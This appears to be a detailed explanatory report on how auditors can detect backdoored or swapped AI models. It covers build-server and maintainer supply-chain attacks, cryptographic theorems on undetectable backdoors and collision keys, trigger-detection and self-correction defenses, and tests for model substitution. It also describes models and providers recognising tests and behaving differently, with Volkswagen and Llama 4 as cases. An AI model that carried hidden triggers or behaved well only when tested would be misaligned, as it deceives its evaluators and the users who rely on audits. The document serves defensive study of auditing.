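SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers probably broke into the company in September 2019. According to Krebs on Security (2021), an Orion update contained their test code by October, and by February 2020 they were inserting a backdoor known as Sunburst. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred of them.

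*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, explains how the attackers put a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software. They installed a program on SolarWinds' build server that watched for the start of an Orion build, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original file when the build finished. The attackers also took care that their changes did not make the build fail, which would have alerted the developers.

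Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the tampering, because the altered file existed only while the server was compiling it. Checking the update's signature would not have revealed it either, because SolarWinds had signed the tampered program as its own.

If engineers had rebuilt Orion on a clean, separate machine, the result would not have contained the backdoor, and comparing it with the released program would have revealed a difference. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) gives SolarWinds as an example of why such checks matter. A gaming laboratory that compiled the source itself would have had the same chance of catching the backdoor. But the comparison works well only if untampered builds match exactly. If every build of Orion differed in thousands of harmless ways, engineers could easily have overlooked one more difference. Because Orion's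 source was private, outsiders would also have needed the company's cooperation to make the comparison.

Signed provenance might have failed if the hijacked server had also written the record, because the server could have recorded the correct source version while compiling something else. A build service that met level 3 would have been harder to attack this way because it starts each build in a fresh environment, where malware from an earlier build can't persist.

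### XZ Utils: an attack by a maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and gained the authority to publish new versions, so they didn't need to break into anything. In early 2024, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 were released with a backdoor that could give the attacker control of computers through ssh, a program for logging in remotely.

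The backdoor was discovered partly by luck. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described how he noticed ssh logins using a surprising amount of computing power on a test version of Debian. Black-box tests of the program's behavior would probably have missed the backdoor, because it obeyed only commands signed with the attacker's secret key. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works on the same principle.

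The attacker had split the backdoor in two. Most of it was in the public source repository, disguised as compressed files for testing the software. One was presented as a corrupted file, which a compression project has good reason to keep. The rest was a line of build instructions that appeared only in the release archives, the packages of source code that distributors download and compile. When someone compiled the program from a release archive, this line started a hidden script that extracted the malicious code from the test files and added it to the program.

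Signatures again gave no protection. Anthony Liguori (2024) pointed out in the mailing-list discussion of Freund's report that the attacker clearly had access to the key used to sign releases. An ordinary reproducible-build check would not have revealed the backdoor either. Debian built the program from the release archive, so anyone rebuilding it from the same archive would have obtained the same backdoored program.

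Anyone who rebuilt the program from the public repository would have got a different program, without the backdoor. Comparing the release archive with the repository would also have revealed the extra line. But release archives often contain files that developers generate automatically and do not keep in the repository, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

It can even be hard to tell which version of a repository an archive came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes a study of 2,984 Python packages. Matching packages to repository versions by label appeared to work for 85% of them. For the remaining 15%, auditors had more than 10.3 million changes to examine. The researchers cut that to under 65,000 by comparing file contents.

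If a hosted service had been required to build every release directly from the repository, with provenance to prove it, the attacker would have had to put the missing line in the repository too, where other developers might have noticed it. Mandatory review by a second person would have given another chance to catch the attack, but the reviewer would have had to ask what was inside the test files. Those files had been public for weeks, and nobody is known to have questioned them before Freund's discovery.

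### When the source itself is dishonest

If Jia Tan had put the whole backdoor in the public repository, every copy of the program could have matched its source. Independent rebuilders would have gotten the same result, the provenance could have been accurate, and diverse double-compiling would have shown only that the compiler matched its own source. Levsen makes the general point that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly.

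These methods can force an attacker to put the backdoor somewhere a reviewer can look. That would have seriously hindered the SolarWinds attackers, who would have had to leave their code in files that the company's own developers read and edited. Putting the backdoor there also creates a record of who made the change and when, which can deter an insider who expects an investigation.

But someone still has to read the source and understand it. That is feasible for the short control program of a slot machine. It is much harder for a large project maintained by a few volunteers, and harder still when some of the build inputs are data. The XZ test files counted as source code, although nobody could have learned what they did by reading them. AI developers also build their products largely from data, so an auditor who repeated a training run would face a similar problem.

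## Do the proofs apply to models in use?

An auditor who can't establish how a developer built a model has to examine the model itself, and the cryptographers' theorems limit what that examination can achieve. Those limits vary with the auditor's access.

The proofs apply to almost any model in use when testers have only black-box access. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works with every training procedure. Their theorem concerns classifiers, but the same argument covers a model that writes text, because the backdoored version answers exactly as the original would unless the prompt contains a valid signature. A 512-bit signature fits into 86 ordinary characters, so a prompt can easily hold one. A company that offers its model only through an online service could put the signature check in the software that passes prompts to the model, without altering the weights.

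A developer can also build the signature check into the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a network with four layers can verify some kinds of signature, so adding the check to a deeper network need not make it deeper. A tester who reads the weights might still notice the check, and the theorems that rule out such detection cover far fewer models.

### Gaps in the 2022 white-box theorem

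The main white-box theorem from 2022 concerns Random Fourier Features, which produces networks with one hidden layer. A large language model has dozens of layers, and a hidden signal would have to pass through all of them to affect the answer.

The first-layer weights in these networks are random numbers that training never changes, whereas most developers train every weight. Training every weight would not make the tampering easier to detect, because the proof by reduction would still work, but it might remove the backdoor.

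The proof also depends on knowing exactly what clean models look like. In the proof, an honest firm draws the first-layer weights from a bell curve, so cryptographers can ask whether tampered weights can be told apart from numbers drawn that way. Nobody can describe the weights of honestly trained language models this precisely. One could define clean models as whatever honest training would produce with different random numbers, but nobody knows enough about those models to prove that a particular tampered model could not be told apart from them.

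### A backdoor weaker than an ordinary attack

Even where the theorem applies, the backdoor may be of little use to the key holder. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026 by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, reports Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's observation that someone with the classifier but not the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

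Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite. They wrote that naturally occurring adversarial examples require a change of about √d to an input with d entries, while the keyholder needs a much smaller one. For a million entries, √d is 1,000, and the keyholder's change could be 100 or less. But the √d figure comes from general results showing that most inputs lie within roughly that distance of a point where the classifier changes its answer, so the distance in a particular classifier could be much shorter.

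The formula for this classifier suggests that changing a single entry of the input x can reverse its decision. Each wave depends on gᵢ · x, and the entries of gᵢ are typically about 1 in size. Adding 1 to one entry of x therefore shifts each wave by a different amount, often by most of a cycle. This changes the sum of the waves unpredictably and should reverse the decision about half the time. An attacker could try one entry after another until the decision changed.

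In the loan example, the firm has its own copy of the classifier. Even if it had trained the classifier honestly, it could search that copy for ordinary adversarial examples and sell them to applicants. The white-box backdoor therefore adds little to what the firm could already do. This objection does not apply to the signature backdoor, because if the original classifier has no adversarial examples, only the keyholder can feasibly produce any for the backdoored version.

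### A theorem for deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa designed a backdoor that avoids this objection and can hide in a network with many layers. It lets its holder produce collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that get almost the same output. To compare the keyholder with everyone else, they define the strength of a backdoor as

strength = (smallest gap in output that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve) / (largest gap in output between the keyholder's pairs)

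A backdoor with a strength above 1 lets its holder produce closer collisions than anyone else feasibly can. The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a table A of random numbers from the bell curve. This gives a shorter list of m numbers. Training never changes the table.
- The later layers together may stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only within limits. The ratio of the most they stretch to the least is called the distortion, β.
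- Inputs consist of whole numbers in a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels from 0 to 255.

The backdoor key z is a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer chooses z first and then draws the table so that every row, multiplied by z, gives almost exactly zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the output of the first layer:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers cannot magnify the difference by much, so the final outputs are also nearly the same.

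Someone who has the table but not the key has to choose a plus or minus sign for each of the n columns so that the numbers in each of the m rows almost cancel. If n is 100 times m, the best known efficient method reduces the row totals to about a tenth of their usual size, while the keyholder's signs reduce them to about 1/2^100. Earlier proofs show that coming anywhere near the keyholder's result is as hard as the lattice problems behind the 2022 theorem. An attacker can't look for a collision in the later layers instead, because those layers are not allowed to shrink distances by much.

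A tester with unlimited computing time could detect the 2022 backdoors, which are only computationally undetectable, but would hardly do better against this backdoor, which is statistically undetectable. Nearly every honest table happens to have at least one set of signs this good, so a tester who found one would not know whether the trainer had planted it. The trainer's method favors tables with more of these sets, but almost all tables have about the same number.

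The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models measures statistical undetectability. It equals the largest advantage any tester could have, however powerful their computer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If m is 100 and n is a million, the bound is 0.01, so a tester would guess correctly at most about 50.5% of the time.

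A simple test comes close to this limit. The tester adds up the squares of all the numbers in the table. For an honest table, the total should be about mn, and it typically varies by about √(2mn). Planting the key lowers the total by about m, which is √(m/(2n)) times the usual variation. The advantage is too large to be negligible in the cryptographers' sense, but a tester with one model to examine would learn very little from it.

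The strength of the backdoor is at least roughly

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

so it grows exponentially as the first layer compresses the input more. For inputs with a million entries and no distortion (β = 1), the two formulas give:

| m | n/m | Strength, at least about | Tester's advantage, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 8 billion | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10^25 | 0.10 |

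Extra layers weaken the guarantee. The leaky ReLU, a common type of unit, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so a layer of them can shrink some distances a hundredfold while leaving others unchanged. With ten such layers, β could be as high as 10^20. The guaranteed strength in the bottom row would then be about 100,000, and the other rows would have no useful guarantee.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also built a small demonstration network that processes pictures of clothing. Its first layer turns 784 numbers into 256, so n/m is only about 3. At that size, the formulas guarantee only a strength well below 1 and allow a tester's advantage to exceed 0.5. The researchers left the exact total variation distance for future work.

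In separate experiments with a single layer and 100 inputs, the planted key produced totals more than 100 million times smaller than the smallest found by three search methods. But the researchers had planted a key much better than the theorem allows, and a tester with unlimited computing time could recognize such a table as unusual. They consider it plausible that every feasible test would still fail, but have not proved it.

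### What the collisions allow

Collisions are a narrow kind of misbehavior. The keyholder can alter an input with almost no effect on the model's output, but can't choose what that output will be. In the demonstration, the network's outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and an altered copy were much more similar than its outputs for two different boots. A collision could help someone get a change past a system meant to detect it. It would not help a loan applicant turn a rejection into an approval, because the altered application would get nearly the same output as the original. It also would not make a coding model insert a security flaw.

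Many ordinary models also fail to meet the conditions. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories usually has to reduce its internal signals to ten numbers, so some very different pictures end up with similar numbers. The demonstration avoided this by using an embedding model, which gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. Language models take whole numbers as input, because software converts the text into numbered tokens. But training normally adjusts their first layer, and nothing prevents the later layers from treating two different prompts almost identically.

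### Obfuscated language models

One white-box result does cover language models. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the 2022 work in 2024 using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no tester can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. A developer can use the technique to hide a check for a secret trigger that a tester would otherwise find by reading the model.

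Cryptographers know how to build such scramblers from well-studied assumptions, but the scramblers are far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs. A scrambler can hide which program it scrambled, but not that it scrambled one. An auditor who found a scrambled program inside an ordinary language model could refuse to approve the model without knowing what the program did.

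### Would an auditor accept this definition of clean?

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to backdoor pre-trained, multi-layer image classifiers. It proves that no feasible test of the weights can reliably distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, provided that an assumption like the one behind the 2022 result for ReLU networks holds.

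Whether the proofs apply to models in use depends largely on what counts as a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues count a model as clean if it gives the same answers as an honestly trained original, even if honest training would never have produced its weights. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its answers, so a sound detector must not reject a model that always answers as a clean one would. This standard is reasonable for the situation they study, in which someone downloads a model from a public website and has only its weights to examine.

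The theorem doesn't cover an auditor who can demand the original weights and reject changes the developer can't explain, and such an auditor doesn't have to accept this standard. They can subtract the original weights from the delivered ones, as Khilar's method does, and ask the developer to explain the differences. The differences may have innocent causes, such as further training or rounding the weights to save memory, but the auditor can ask for records of these steps and try to repeat them. If the developer can't account for a change, the auditor can reject the model without proving that the change contains a backdoor, or insist that the developer release the original instead.

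The developer could supply an original that already contains the backdoor, so the auditor would also need evidence from the time of training, such as a hash the developer gave an outsider before making any later changes.

No theorem yet shows that a backdoor in a language model trained in the usual way can escape every feasible white-box test. This is only slightly reassuring, because researchers extended such proofs from networks with one hidden layer to networks with many in four years, and no theorem guarantees that a test would find such a backdoor either. In the blind audits, testers missed behavior that people had hidden with ordinary training and no cryptography.

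### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

The theorems so far concern a tester who must judge a model before anyone uses it. A defender who watches the model at work has an easier question to answer, which is whether one particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this question as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
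2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model and a random input, or the backdoored model and the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole model.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on how ε compares with the VC dimension of the models the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that those models can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that approve every loan below some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because they can approve or reject any single amount but can never approve the larger of two amounts and reject the smaller. The defender can win almost every time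 if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender checks whether the suspect model's answer on the suspicious input fits its normal behavior. They use the suspect model to label a batch of random inputs, train a new model on the batch and run it on the suspicious input. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the batch probably contains none of them. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes the majority answer. If it differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger. With a backdoor that affects one input in a million, a VC dimension of 1,000 and batches of about 200,000 inputs, the defender would be wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

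Extremely rare triggers are therefore the easiest to catch in this game, although they are the hardest to find by random testing. But the method is impractical for a language model, since the defender would have to train many new models to check one prompt. It also takes exponential time in general, though Christiano and colleagues prove that it is efficient when that kind of model can be learned efficiently from examples.

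Some models, such as decision trees, allow a much faster check. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of reaching a particular answer that takes 30 questions is 1 in 2^30. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about one input in a million can take that many questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs generally takes this many questions to reach, so the defender can flag any input that does. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar checks exist for neural networks, but they had few examples.

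Obfuscation limits this approach too. If it is possible, no feasible defense works for every program of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so no feasible defense can work for all neural networks either. However, the proof applies only to a defender who hasn't seen how the attacker built the program. Anyone with the secret key from an earlier stage of the construction could easily recognize the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might likewise help people find triggers in AI models that learn to misbehave without anyone intending it.

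A larger problem for an auditor is that the trigger in this game is random, while a dishonest developer would normally choose it. Christiano and colleagues had to make it random because the defender can't win otherwise. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an honest model that already treated that input as a special case, then "backdoor" it by removing the exception, so that the backdoored model looked like the ordinary one.

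### Why added noise is not enough

A user who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The computer scientist Or Zamir has compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

One way to do this is randomized smoothing, in which the user makes many copies of an input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that two inputs get nearly the same averaged answer if the distance between them is much smaller than the noise. A keyholder who makes a tiny change to an input therefore barely changes the averaged answer, wherever the backdoor is.

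But the user has to know how large the keyholder's change might be. If the firm's backdoor depends on the last digits of the loan amount, adding random noise of up to $50 would scramble those digits and have little effect on decisions on honest applications. If the backdoor instead required the applicant to raise the request by $5,000, that noise would not stop it. Noise of up to $10,000 might, but the bank could no longer tell a small loan from a large one.

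An attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues explain how to adapt the signature backdoor with an error-correcting code, so that the model can still read the signature after someone adds noise. An attacker who wants the wrong answer on one particular input can also make the model answer wrongly on all nearby inputs. The average will then be wrong too, but the model's overall accuracy will hardly change.

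### Correcting answers with random questions

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs from across its whole range. The method adapts self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. It needs only black-box access, but the user has to know something about the correct answers.

Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function of the input, f(x) = 7x, in arithmetic that wraps around at 101. For any number r,

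f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user can find f(20) without asking the model about 20. They pick a random r, such as 90, and ask about 90 and about 20 + 90, which wraps around to 9. If the model answers both correctly, it gives 24 and 63. The difference is 39, which is f(20), since 7 × 20 = 140 also wraps around to 39.

If the model is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs, a dishonest developer can choose which ones, and could include 20. But r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and so is x + r, so each question has probability e of getting a wrong answer. The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is therefore at most 2e for every x, including a trigger.

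The user can reduce the risk further by repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result. If e is 1%, each calculation fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong less than once in 10,000. The user can estimate e beforehand by testing the model on random inputs whose correct answers they know. The user doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor, and the developer can't avoid the random questions without knowing r in advance.

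The calculation is harder when inputs are measurements within a limited range, because x + r may fall outside it. Even if it doesn't, x + r may not be a typical input, and the developer could have made the model unreliable there. In the method from Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper, the user instead picks two points on a straight line through x. Each point, taken by itself, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The user asks the model about both points, draws a line through the answers and reads off the value at x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few wildly wrong answers.

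This version magnifies small errors, since the two points are usually far from x. For an input with n entries, the proof guarantees only that the corrected answer's error is at most 20n times the model's error on most inputs. A model that estimates house prices from 20 measurements would have to be within $10 for nearly every house to guarantee a corrected estimate within $4,000. A dishonest developer could still choose where the estimate falls within that $4,000 margin. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce both problems in a refined version, which needs some correctly labeled examples and assumes that any errors in the labels are harmless noise.

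The 2024 paper has similar methods for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the correct answers, which the developer does not control. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every possible set of correct answers.

Nobody knows a suitable rule for self-correction in a general language model. The rule would have to combine a request, such as one to summarize a contract, with something random so that the result looked like any other prompt, and then recover the right summary from the model's replies to such prompts. Many requests don't have a single correct answer to recover. Rewording the prompt at random might disable a trigger that depended on exact words, but a trigger that depended on meaning would survive, just as a large change to a loan application survives a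 small amount of noise.

Self-correction also requires the model to be right, or very nearly right, on most inputs. A secret loyalty that slightly tilted a large share of a model's answers would violate that requirement. Many of the answers to the random questions would then be tilted too, and taking their majority or median would not remove the tilt.

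## Is the tested system the one people use?

A developer can deceive a tester without cryptography, either by building a product that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, or by submitting one product for testing and giving the public another. Hash checks like those on slot machines can expose a switched product. They would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

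### How Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

US regulators judge a car's emissions mainly by a laboratory test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published second-by-second speed schedule. The main schedule covers about 11 miles in 31 minutes of driving. Using one schedule for every car makes the results comparable but also makes the test easy for the car's software to recognize. The driven wheels turn at up to 57 miles an hour, the speed follows a known pattern, and nobody turns the steering wheel.

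Volkswagen's engine software checked for these signs. It monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015. The software had two sets of engine settings, and Volkswagen told regulators that one was meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that with the other set, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software.

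The road tests that exposed this were meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned the tests on diesels sold in the United States. West Virginia University did the work for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In spring 2013, the team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways.

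WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers at a California government laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

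The road test succeeded where certification had failed because the software treated anything that didn't look like the laboratory test as ordinary driving, so the researchers didn't have to know how it recognized a test. They also had a legal limit in grams per mile to compare their results with. Because the cars polluted in all normal driving, almost any trip would have revealed the problem. But thousands of kilometers of normal use would probably not reveal a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger.

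The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. A timeline from the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019), dates the final report to May 2014, a voluntary recall to December and the confession by Volkswagen's engineers to September 3, 2015, nearly 16 months after the report. According to EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed technical problems in the meantime and confessed only when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The researchers could not have forced the company to give one. Later in September 2015, EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software.

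### How an AI developer could recognize a test

AI tests have recognizable features, such as multiple-choice formats or scenarios that would be odd in real life. Language models can often detect that they are being tested even if nobody trained them to, and a dishonest developer could train a model to behave differently when it detects those features.

The provider, meaning the company that sells access to a model, can also recognize test questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare each incoming prompt with a list of known test questions, then send any close match to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

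The AI equivalent of a road test is a test that resembles ordinary use. An auditor can send the model real users' past questions, with personal details removed, through ordinary accounts at ordinary times. This works only if neither the model nor the developer can tell these prompts from the rest. The auditor can check this first by mixing test prompts with real ones and asking people, or another model, to pick out the tests. If they do better than chance, the developer probably could too.

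Realistic tests are harder to build when the model does more than answer questions. To test whether an AI agent would steal from a company, an auditor has to invent the company, its emails and its bank accounts, and any inconsistency could reveal that the situation is a test.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

In April 2025, the public leaderboard LMArena ranked a Meta model that differed from the one Meta had released. LMArena shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

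Meta had just released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for a customized version. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score put the customized version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the customized version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The version that Meta had released did much worse when LMArena ranked it. A user's post quoted in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

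Meta had partly disclosed the difference by crediting the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its own rules. LMArena could check how the released model performed because it could get the weights and test them itself. If the model had been available only through Meta's own service, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta to supply the version people use.

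### Can outsiders tell which model is answering?

Most companies use large language models through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and receive replies. They see the name of the model they are paying for but can't see which model is replying. Researchers have developed tests to check whether the name is correct, mainly because providers can save money by substituting a cheaper model.

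Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines the averages of these counts:

MMD = S(copy, copy) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(copy, API)

S(copy, API) is the average similarity between an answer from the copy and one from the API, and the other two terms measure the similarity within each group. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The auditor repeats the calculation with two sets of answers from the trusted copy to find out how large a value chance could produce.

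A test by Gao and colleagues detects alterations to a model, such as watermarks hidden in its text or quantization, which means rounding the weights to save memory. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

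A detected difference does not prove cheating. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025) found that the test flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21%.

The discrepancies can also be too large for formatting to explain. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 model services, 11 gave answers that looked more like a different model's than the advertised model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. In a trial on models whose identities were known, the researchers' main identification method was correct 96% of the time. They warn that a service that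 passes once could still switch models later.

### Catching a provider that cheats only sometimes

A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers, the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs a copy of the model, which can calculate how surprising each token in an answer is and how surprising it should be on average. Each answer then gets a score:

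z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. These settings shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero and then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests, a service fails if the count exceeds a limit of between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

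Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that they classed as honest, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often 200 requests, with answers of up to 400 tokens, exposed a provider that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to another model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
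| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model on different services, so whether the test detects a substitute can depend on how a company runs it. The table also suggests that substitutes are harder to detect when they more closely resemble the original.

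Auditors can't use the test from Mei and colleagues on a model whose weights they don't have. The test from Gao and colleagues needs only sample answers from a trusted source, and Zhang and colleagues also used it on models with secret weights, such as GPT-5, by comparing the resellers' answers with those from the official API. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, likewise need only a trusted service to compare with. They ask obscure factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, where it often gives the same answer every time but other models answer differently. Wrong answers are as useful as right ones. If k of the suspect service's n answers differ from the stored ones, the auditor calculates

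P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

Here p₀ is a cautious upper estimate of how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own stored answers. A service fails if the result is below 5%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its stored ones on 1.3% of 224 questions. Among services claiming to offer that model, one whose answers differed on 5.4% of questions passed, and one whose answers differed on 13.4% failed.

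The method caught all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. It also flagged seven of 28 live services. It is less reliable when a provider substitutes models only occasionally. A provider had to divert between 15% and 55% of its requests, depending on the pair of models, before the method caught it 95% of the time.

Fang and colleagues take their reference answers from the official API. This works against a dishonest reseller but not against a dishonest developer, who also controls the official API. An auditor could instead record the reference answers while examining the model and ask the same questions after its release. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a way to keep checking for changes. They search for prompts on which the model is almost equally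 likely to begin its answer in two ways, because a tiny change to the weights can change which is more likely. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that needs only black-box access.

All of these tests look for differences in answers to fairly ordinary prompts. Suppose a developer submits a clean model and then releases a copy with a backdoor. Careless backdoor training might also change the model's other answers enough to notice. Gao and colleagues detected more than half of the models that had received even one round of further training on 1,000 examples. But a copy with Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor would give the same answers as the clean model to every prompt an auditor could feasibly send, so it would pass every test of this kind.

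### Checking a sample of live traffic

A company could give the auditor's accounts the approved model and other customers a different one. To prevent this, an auditor can pick real requests from a log after the company has answered them and rerun them on a stored copy of the approved model. The company then has to answer every request as if the auditor might check it. The method depends on the log being complete and accurate, though customers could help by supplying their own records.

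If each check gave a definite result, 300 randomly chosen requests without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that the wrong model had answered fewer than about 1% of all requests. But a single check rarely does. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with every model set to choose the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. The auditor therefore has to use statistical tests, which need more requests.

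Testers can check this more easily if the service also returns log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to detect small changes to a model far more cheaply than earlier methods. But many providers don't offer log probabilities, and a provider that wanted to conceal a change could stop offering them.

### Hashes and attestation

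The auditor can take a hash of the approved weights, which anyone can later compare with a hash of the weights in use. Someone other than the company has to calculate the second hash, because the company could simply copy the first from the audit report. The calculation has to be done on the machines that serve the public, and a large service may have thousands of them. Even then, a server could keep the approved file on its disk while running another. Quantization also changes the hash, so the auditor has to approve each quantized version separately.

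Attestation is meant to solve this problem by having the hardware report what it is running. Some processors can set aside a protected area that even the server's owner should not be able to read or alter. The process works roughly as follows:

1. When the protected area starts up, the processor takes a hash of the software that it loads. That software takes a hash of the weights.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so the server can't reuse an old report.
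3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved system.

The auditor must also send prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Otherwise, the company could show the auditor one machine and answer from another.

The slowdown is modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without this protection. With 64 requests at a time, the protection reduced total output by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%.

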